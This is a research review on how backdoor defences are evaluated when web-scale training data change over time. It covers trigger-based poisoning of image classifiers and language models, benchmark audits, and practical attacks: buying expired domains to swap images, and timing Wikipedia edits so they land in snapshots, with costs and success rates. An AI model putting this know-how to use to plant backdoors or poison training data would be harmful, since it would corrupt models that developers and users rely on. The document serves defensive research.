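# Evaluating backdoor defences when web-scale training data change over time

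## Backdoors, defences and shifting training data

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a prompt or a faint pattern of pixels. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. The attacker usually plants the backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering some training examples or adding new ones. Researchers call a model trained on the poisoned data a victim model.

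Models trained on text and images from the public web are exposed to backdoor attacks because anyone can publish there and developers cannot read everything they collect. Developers also keep collecting data for years, during which vocabulary, image styles, topics and attackers' methods change. Researchers have mostly tested defences on small datasets that do not change, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to large, changing ones.

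### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated an early image backdoor using a dataset of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign and changed the label to "speed limit". The model trained on this data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned copies. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

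The same attack works on text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained a neural network on 10,000 film reviews to tell positive from negative. They took 100 negative reviews, inserted an irrelevant 15-word sentence about having watched a 3D film with friends, and relabelled the reviews as positive. The resulting model classed about 95% of negative reviews containing the sentence as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 84.5% to 84.4%.

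A little poisoned data can have a large effect because training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples it gets. The shape of a stop sign doesn't help the model predict the label "speed limit", but the yellow square does, so the model learns to rely on the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested this explanation by putting a trigger only on images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, with every label correct. The attack mostly failed, since the model could classify those images by their normal features without relying much on the trigger. The attack worked when the researchers first distorted the images slightly, so that they were harder for a model to classify but still looked correctly labelled to a person. These "clean-label" attacks are difficult for defenders because a person checking the data for wrong labels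 finds none.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or inserted. In the film-review experiment it was 1% (100 out of 10,000). The rate can be misleading for web-scale data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). An evaluation that gives only a percentage therefore omits the number of poisoned documents, which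 mattered most in these experiments.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, or ASR. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,f(T(x)) = t \;\mid\; y \neq t\,\right]$$

where $x$ is a test input, $y$ its true class, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, $f$ the model and $t$ the attacker's target class. In practice the tester discards every test input that already belongs to the target class, adds the trigger to the rest and counts how many land in the target class. The discarding matters. In a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would put 10% of all triggered inputs in the target class, simply because they belong there.

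Attack success rate (ASR) means little without clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on test inputs that carry no trigger. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, with 100 in each of ten classes and "bird" as the target, ASR is measured on the 900 images that are not birds.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model, no defence | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| After defence A | 910 of 1,000 (91%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
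| After defence B | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |

Defence B wins on ASR alone, but it has left the model useless, because the model now answers "cat" to everything. This happens in real tests too. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of published defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and several of them reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero.

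Some testers combine the two numbers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences on images, report a defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0, \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

Defence A scores 0.94 and defence B scores 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in their true class. Unlike ASR, this shows when a defence has stopped the model from giving the attacker's answer but the model gives another wrong answer instead.

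Backdoor attacks on models that generate text often have no target class, so the definitions have to be adapted. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not. This version of clean accuracy only measures whether the language switches, so a model whose English had become much worse could still score 100%.

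### What defenders do, and what they need

Defenders have two broad tasks. Detection means deciding whether a training example, an incoming input or a whole model is backdoored. Purification means changing a trained model to remove the backdoor while preserving normal performance. A defender's options depend largely on when they get access.

Before training, the defender can search the dataset for examples that do not fit. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the dominant approach is to pass the examples through a model, inspect its internal representations, and filter out or repair any examples that look anomalous. Turner and colleagues tried a cruder filter. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score 50,000 training images, 100 of which they had poisoned in the standard way, with wrong labels. The poisoned images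 tended to have a high loss, meaning that the classifier's answer was far from the label. Inspecting the 300 images with the highest loss would have revealed about 20 of the poisoned ones. This kind of defence requires the full training set and, often, a small set of examples known to be clean.

A defender who controls the training run can look for poisoned examples by tracking each example's loss. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) explains that the loss on poisoned examples often falls faster than the loss on clean ones early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the examples with suspiciously low loss in the first rounds of training and later makes the model unlearn them. The filter in the previous paragraph looks for high loss instead because its classifier had never been trained on the trigger, whereas a model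 training on poisoned data learns the trigger quickly. Anti-Backdoor Learning needs no clean examples, but it needs control over the whole of training, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

After training, the defender may have only the model and a few clean examples. Neural Cleanse, a detection method, reconstructs a possible trigger from the model. Fine-pruning, a purification method, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, since some of them may serve only the backdoor. A simpler purification method is to continue training the model briefly on clean examples. STRIP runs while the model is in use. It perturbs each input and raises an alarm if the model's output hardly changes, which suggests that a trigger is determining the output.

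Several of these methods fit web-scale models poorly. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that Neural Cleanse works only on classifiers and that STRIP depends on inputs of a single type, such as images alone. Many also rely on reference data, meaning the examples or models, usually presumed clean, that a defender uses to calibrate or run a defence. Most of the 32 defences in BackdoorBench take clean examples as an input, and Abad and colleagues describe access to a clean set as a standard assumption. This is a large assumption for a company that scrapes billions of pages, because someone must have vouched for the clean examples on a particular date.

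### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model or defence and the data it later receives. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change in the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ between a source and a target. Researchers then ask which part of that distribution has changed.

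In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts on two social platforms. The mix of posts differs between the platforms, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either.

In label shift, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. An example would be if three quarters of next year's film reviews were positive instead of half, but reviews of each kind still read as they do now. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists two other names for it, prior probability shift and class-prior change.

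The relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, can also change, which is called concept shift. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray with a certain patchy pattern, which a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

A change of this last sort may affect one feature and leave the others alone. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs in which nearly all waterbirds appear against water. The model may learn to rely on the background and then fail on waterbirds on land. Like that background, a backdoor trigger has no real connection to the label that training has tied it to, but an attacker chose the trigger. A defence that looks for shortcuts may therefore also flag shortcuts that no attacker planted, and which of these exist will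 depend on when the data were collected.

There is little reason to expect web data to change in only one of these ways over several years. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) studies a form of shift that includes both covariate and label shift, and notes that critics have found neither assumption sufficient on its own for common tasks.

### What can change, and what the usual test holds still

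In a backdoor evaluation, the clean data, the attack and the defender's reference data can each change independently. Turner and colleagues' crude filter shows how the effects of these changes would differ.

Turner and colleagues ran the filter on one fixed dataset, so the effects of the following three changes are untested predictions from how it works. If new kinds of photograph enter the clean data, many will get a high loss because the small classifier was not trained on anything like them, and these false alarms will displace poisoned images from the 300 that a person inspects. If the clean data stay the same but the attacker switches to clean-label poisoning, the inspector may still see poisoned images but will find no wrong label to identify them. If the defender replaces the 1,024 reference images with newer ones from the web, the new images will match the current data better, but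 they may include some of the attacker's, in which case the classifier may learn the trigger and give poisoned examples a *low* loss.

To test a defence, researchers usually take one snapshot of a dataset and split it at random into training and test data, or use the split that comes with it. They poison part of the training data with a published attack, train a victim model, and measure ASR and clean accuracy. Then they apply the defence and measure both again. BackdoorBench does this for 12 attacks and 16 defences on four image datasets and four model designs. Its poisoning rates run from 0.1% to 10%, so even the lowest is hundreds of times the 0.00016% that was enough for Souly and colleagues, though BackdoorBench's rate counts images and theirs counts tokens.

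This protocol does not test change in the clean data, because a random split mixes old and new examples in both halves. It does not test change in the reference data either. The defences in BackdoorBench that further train the model on clean examples get 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 of 50,000 examples for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Those examples come from the same source as the data under test, and the researcher knows that they are clean. The protocol partly tests change in the attack. Its twelve attacks offer some variety, but all of them were already public when the test began, so the researcher can adjust the defence to them. A real defender has to choose a defence before knowing what triggers attackers will invent.

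## Surveys and audits of published defence evaluations

Researchers have published hundreds of backdoor defences and evaluated most of them using some version of the test just described. Several groups have since surveyed how researchers tested these defences, or have rerun the tests. Their results show which conditions researchers leave out and which reported numbers are misleading. They cannot show how a defence performs on data collected later, because the reruns use the same kind of fixed dataset as the original tests.

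### What researchers test on

Abad and colleagues read 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. They report that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. In the introduction they describe this as the share that used either dataset, but in the conclusion they describe it as the share that used no others, which would be a much worse finding. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

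CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, so researchers who tested a defence on it in 2025 used images at least 16 years old. The two most common attacks in the survey were BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint trigger image over the whole picture. Both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. This count favours old attacks, because researchers have had more years to test against them, but Abad and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of papers used recent ones.

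About 58% of the defence papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. The omission in the other 42% is a serious gap, because testing against an adaptive attack is the closest that an evaluation on old data can come to testing against attacks invented later.

The defences that researchers study also differ from the ones that developers of web-scale models need. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and 33% work during training. Fewer than 5% filter the data before training, although a company that scrapes its own data could do so. Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run, which matters a great deal when it has to check billions of examples.

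For each paper, Abad and colleagues recorded the publication year, the datasets, models and attacks, the poisoning rates, the metrics, and what the defender knows and can access. They did not record when the data were collected, or whether the test data came from a later period than the training data, so readers cannot tell from the survey how many of the 183 defences, if any, were tested on a time-based split. They do mention one theoretical framework, Wang and Feizi's 2023 work on temporal robustness to data poisoning. Wang and Feizi tested it against distribution shift but not against any specific attack.

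The survey's recommendations also omit testing on data from a later date. Abad and colleagues ask for more varied datasets and models, recent attacks, repeated runs and adaptive attackers. They warn that a defence tested on only one family of models can become outdated, but they are referring to changes in model design.

### BackdoorBench

Comparing defences takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022 because researchers were comparing new methods with only a few earlier ones, on few models and datasets, and because many published methods were hard to reproduce. The first version had eight attacks and nine defences. The expanded version has 20 and 32, with results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings across different settings. Anyone can download the poisoned data and the victim models, so two groups can test their defences on the same model. But designers can also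 tune a defence to those models, which a hidden test set would prevent.

The results come from four fixed image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), a set of German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet, the largest, with 100,000 training images. Even within this narrow range, Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower defence effectiveness rate on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three. Defended models were also worse at assigning triggered images to their true class when the dataset had more classes.

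A defence's results at one poisoning rate may not hold at another, and a higher rate does not always make the backdoor harder to remove. With fine-tuning and three related methods, ASR after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues compared one attack at 5% and 10% to find out why. At 5%, the victim model already classified 99% of the defender's clean examples correctly, so further training on them changed it little and left more of the backdoor in place. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and the same training changed it much more. If this explanation is right, a good result for fine-tuning at 10% may not carry over even to 5%, let alone to the far lower rates at which Souly and colleagues implanted backdoors.

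### From handwritten digits to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 new experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four model designs, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They report 16 defences in their abstract but 15 elsewhere, possibly because their list of 16 puts two in a single row. They ran each defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are.

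On MNIST, the best defence was PDB, in which the defender plants a protective backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. It kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. On CIFAR-100, the best overall defence was Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which trains the victim model to imitate a copy the defender has fine-tuned on clean examples. With NAD, clean accuracy was roughly 65% to 75% and ASR was about 25% on three of the four model designs.

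PDB and NAD both failed on ImageNet-1K. PDB produced no result, apparently because it did not finish within the ten-hour limit, and NAD left the model unusable. Only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the poisoned data, worked on ImageNet-1K, although it had done badly on CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over attacks and model designs at a poisoning rate of 1%. It also includes I-BAU, which searches for image changes that act like a trigger and trains the model to ignore them, and BadExpert, which looks for triggered inputs while the model is in use.

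| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

NAD's ASR is probably 50% because each model it destroyed puts every image in the same class. Such a model classifies one image in 1,000 correctly, an accuracy of 0.1%. Its ASR is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so the average over several models can fall anywhere in between. NAD's ASR was also 50% in the runs without poison, which supports this explanation because those models had no backdoor to trigger.

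The ImageNet-1K results also cover fewer attacks. Two of the five, AdvDoor and Narcissus, had an attack success rate below 2% on undefended models, so there was little for a defence to remove.

Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, did work on CIFAR-100, and it was harder to defend against than attacks with simpler triggers. PDB and NAD could reduce the ASR of those simpler attacks to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, the defences with the lowest ASR also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which steers the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part, gave the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. In a separate test, methods for detecting backdoored models caught BadNets and AdvDoor but missed Narcissus.

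To measure how much a defence's results vary between datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. Let $a_{e,i}$ be the ASR that a defence leaves in experiment $e$ on dataset $i$, and let $\bar{a}_e$ be the average of that experiment's results over all $n$ datasets. With $E$ experiments, the defence's score is

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,n}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_{e,i}-\bar{a}_e\right|$$

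Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 35%. The three results differ from it by 25, 10 and 35 points, so the MADS is the average of those differences, 70/3, or about 23 points.

A low MADS means that a defence behaves consistently, but it can be consistently bad. A defence that does nothing scores zero if the attack succeeds 95% of the time on all three datasets. A defence that ruins every model also scores zero if it leaves an ASR of 0% on all three. The formula has no term for clean accuracy, so the score does not distinguish this second defence from a successful one.

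The actual scores have this problem. PDB, I-BAU, and Trap and Replace came closest to zero, but on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU left clean accuracy of about 2% and Trap and Replace about 15%. PDB's score can only reflect the two smaller datasets. Abad and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves. Anyone who adapted the score to compare ASR across years of web data would have to report clean accuracy next to it.

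A comparison of ASR between years would also have to allow for chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A difference between two years would mean little unless it exceeded the difference between two runs on the same data.

### What a defence does to a clean model

Some of the models in these experiments were trained on unpoisoned data. On CIFAR-100, these clean models had accuracies of 72% to 91% without a defence, depending on the design, but I-BAU reduced the average to about 40%. Most of the surveyed papers do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model, so when they report a fall in clean accuracy, readers cannot tell how much of it comes from removing the backdoor and how much the defence would cause in any model.

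Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, addressed this with a control that they call a never-poisoned twin. It is a model trained by the same recipe as the victim model, with the same random seed, but with the original examples in place of the poisoned ones. The tester applies the same defence to both models and calculates

$$\text{reported cost} = Q(\theta_{\text{pois}}) - Q(\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{pois}})), \qquad \text{tare} = Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{twin}}))$$

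where $Q$ is clean accuracy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the defence, $\theta_{\text{pois}}$ is the victim model and $\theta_{\text{twin}}$ is its twin. The name comes from weighing goods, where the tare is the weight of the empty container.

Xu and colleagues ran eight BackdoorBench defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10, using eleven pairs of models. BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they trained each twin on 50,000 images that included ten poisoned ones, and kept only twins with an attack success rate below 5%. Seven of the defences reduced the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, reduced it by 33 points, which they treat as a failure of the method rather than a side effect. The table shows five of the seven. SAU is similar to I-BAU.

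| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model (points) | Loss on the twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The figure for fine-tuning may be zero. With a twin that had no poisoned images, the loss was 0.07 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

SAU and I-BAU reduced the clean model's accuracy more than the poisoned model's. For SAU, this is largely because the clean model started about two points higher and both models ended with nearly the same accuracy. The difference between the two columns is therefore not simply the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that it is.

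The loss on the clean twin matters most to developers who do not know whether their model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected loss from applying a defence is $(1-p)$ times the loss on the clean twin plus $p$ times the loss reported for poisoned models. For SAU with $p = 0.01$, that is $0.99 \times 2.70 + 0.01 \times 1.39$, or about 2.69 points, compared with 1.39 when only poisoned models are tested.

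The performance lost to a defence also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a test on models without backdoors, fine-pruning lowered performance by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Losses reported in papers that assume different amounts of clean data are therefore not comparable.

### A training setting that reverses the result

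Xu and colleagues also found a fault in how BackdoorBench trains some of its victim models. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model can settle. BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and gradually lowers the rate for most attacks. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, however, the first reduction is scheduled for epoch 100, when training is over. The inventors of these attacks had trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark's developers shortened the training without moving the reductions earlier.

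The resulting models are under-trained, so a defence that trains them further can raise their clean accuracy, making the apparent accuracy loss from the defence negative. To check the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped only the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to matching models that had never been poisoned and averaged the results.

| Training recipe | Learning rate falls during training? | Twin's accuracy before defence | Average loss from defence (points) |
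|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original setting | No | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped setting | Yes | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, original setting | Yes | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped setting | No | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Whether clean accuracy rose or fell depended on the schedule, not the attack, in 131 of 132 combinations of defence and random seed. The benchmark's defence effectiveness rate hides the anomaly because its formula counts any rise in clean accuracy as no change.

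The fault has affected published claims. Xu and colleagues had one person read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defence, and judged that two of them relied on the under-trained models to claim that their defence loses no accuracy. One of these defences, CGD, was reported to improve clean accuracy by 3.4% for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD on never-poisoned twins, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 0.41 points with the corrected one.

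A similar mistake could easily occur in a study of change over time. BadNets dates from 2017, and WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP date from 2020 to 2022. Someone who compared old and new attacks on BackdoorBench might conclude that backdoors have become easier to remove, even though part of the difference comes from one setting in a configuration file.

Subtracting the twin's loss does not change how defences rank against a given attack, because they all start from the same victim model. The audit's main experiments all used CIFAR images, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%. When the researchers repeated the schedule swap at 1%, most of the attacks failed to plant a backdoor, and the researchers recorded all four of their advance predictions for that rate as failed.

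### Losses that an average hides

Clean accuracy can also mislead because it averages over classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of each class before and after purification. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, they define the preservation loss as

$$D_c = \max\left(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\right)$$

The change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in each class, weighted by the class's share of the test images. With 100 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only half a point, and a gain in another class can cancel it.

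Song and colleagues tested six purification methods against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a German traffic-sign dataset. In each case, they chose the purified model with the highest clean accuracy among those with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% or less, as an ordinary evaluation would. One method, D3, pushes the model's weights away from their backdoored starting values. Against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-100, it reduced ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. Against the BadNets attack on the same dataset, ANP, a neuron-pruning method, lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52 points.

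Checking only the target class would often miss the largest of these losses. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target was never the worst-affected class. Different methods also tended to harm different classes. The median overlap between two methods' worst-affected classes was 0.22, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets.

Some of the smaller losses are probably noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the largest of 100 noisy differences will look bad by chance alone, though chance is unlikely to produce a loss of 52 points. Song and colleagues did not run the methods on never-poisoned twins, so the losses may come from further training on a small clean set rather than from removing the backdoor. For Input-Aware, they give a learning rate of 0.01 and mention no reduction, so under-training may account for some of the overall gain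 in the D3 example. Their study concerns normal performance, but they also cite evidence that a backdoor can return after purification, so a low ASR can be misleading too.

The class-level losses would matter more under label shift. The class that lost 52 points under ANP makes up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set. If it made up 10% of the images the model receives, and accuracy within each class stayed the same, the overall loss would rise from 1.9 points to about 6.5. The 6.5 figure is calculated from the published averages, because Song and colleagues used only the standard test sets, in which every CIFAR-100 class is equally common.

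## Evidence from real web datasets

Publishers of many web-scale datasets release only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, rather than a fixed set of images like CIFAR-10. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that storing so many images is expensive and that sharing copies raises privacy and copyright problems. Each user therefore downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the index, and gets whatever those websites serve that day.

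Two researchers who test a defence on the same index may therefore be using different data. The delay between indexing and download also gives attackers a chance to poison the data, and it introduces anomalies that a detector can mistake for poison.

### Dead links and changed pages

Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million captioned web images. In 2023 they downloaded the images again from the same addresses. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million files were identical to the originals. Many of the other 1.8 million may still show the same picture, since resizing or recompressing an image changes the file.

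Text changes too. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a text dataset from 26 crawls of German university websites between 2012 and 2025. On 3 August 2026 they tried to download a sample of 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs from their original addresses. The table shows the share they could still download.

| Format | From the February 2013 crawl | From the June 2025 crawl | All crawls |
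|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 19% | 75% | 36% |
| PDFs | 18% | 83% | 40% |

A quarter of the web pages from the latest crawl were unavailable after 14 months. Some of them may still exist, because the researchers skipped pages whose owners now forbid automated downloading. Many surviving pages had changed. About 29% of the sampled web pages still yielded text, but only about 9% yielded text close to the archived version (calculated from the published figures). Exact matches were rarer, at 5% for web pages and 8% for PDFs. The PDF figure exaggerates the change, because the text-recognition software often read an identical file differently the second time. All the sites were academic, and other parts of the web may change faster or more slowly.

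Some kinds of image are slightly more likely to disappear than others. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared images that no longer download from CommonPool, a very large index of captioned images, with images that still do. The missing images were larger on average, contained more faces and matched their captions better, but the differences were small.

Users' own download rules change the data further. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collects 100,000 images from the Incidents1M index. When a link is dead, the program tries another address from the list, so a later run could produce a different set of images. It also has to reject error pages served as image files. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) tracks two survival rates in a new crawl, the share of addresses that return a file and the share that also pass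 quality checks. A rule against small images caused most of the losses after download. An evaluation on web data should give both rates and the download date, or readers can't tell what the defence was tested on.

Publishers can avoid these problems by storing the images, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does, but copyright makes this difficult for most web images. The date an image first appeared online is also hard to establish. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found an archive date for only 22.7% of a million CommonPool URLs.

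### Split-view poisoning

When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and serve new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher of the index and a later user see different content at the same address. The attacker controls the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the index.

To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if it had no DNS record, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The table shows six of the datasets.

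| Dataset | Release year | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

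Older datasets are generally more exposed, but a new one isn't safe. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and they checked it the same day. An attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so some of the domains collected earliest had expired before release.

The attack only affects people who download the data after an attacker buys the domain. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. By this measure, they recorded over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, with at least 29 a month for CC3M alone.

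They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model trained on this data gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In a second version, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90% of trials. Neither attack is a backdoor, because each affects one image and uses no trigger. The results show that an attacker can get enough images into the data to change a model, but they don't show how reliably the same number would plant a backdoor.

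Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out this attack by searching CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, which belonged to a domain speculator and returned an advertisement for every image request, and none in LAION-400M. The search covered two datasets in 2022 and one method of attack, so it can't rule out other kinds of poisoning or more recent attacks.

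One proposed defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code, computed from the file, that changes whenever the file does. A downloader recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the most widely used download program can check them. But this check also discards harmless images. On the 2023 copy of CC3M, it would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. A looser check that tolerates small edits would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the publisher computed the hashes.

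### Frontrunning poisoning

Some datasets are snapshots, in which the publisher stores the content itself. Wikipedia releases copies of its articles twice a month, which developers use to train language models. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied remains in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

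The researchers used public records to estimate how often malicious edits would end up in a Wikipedia snapshot, without editing any articles themselves. Wikipedia copied its articles in a regular order, and in most cases the researchers could predict the time at which a given article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edit history, roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. Combining the timing predictions with the reversion times, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

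These figures assume that the attacker makes only one attempt on each article, which could make them too low. They also don't account for blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing, which would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia, though an attacker would need to poison far less than that.

Wikipedia could copy its articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. The researchers estimate that this would protect about 90% of articles, because editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A day's wait would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Both methods work less well on articles that few people watch, and they fail if a malicious edit looks legitimate to editors. Common Crawl, a much larger public archive of web pages,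 has no editors to make corrections.

Frontrunning also makes test data harder to label. Someone who checks a suspicious passage against the live article will find the corrected text, even though the model trained on the malicious version, so the evaluator has to keep both the snapshot and the edit history.

### Detecting poisoned images in CLIP training data

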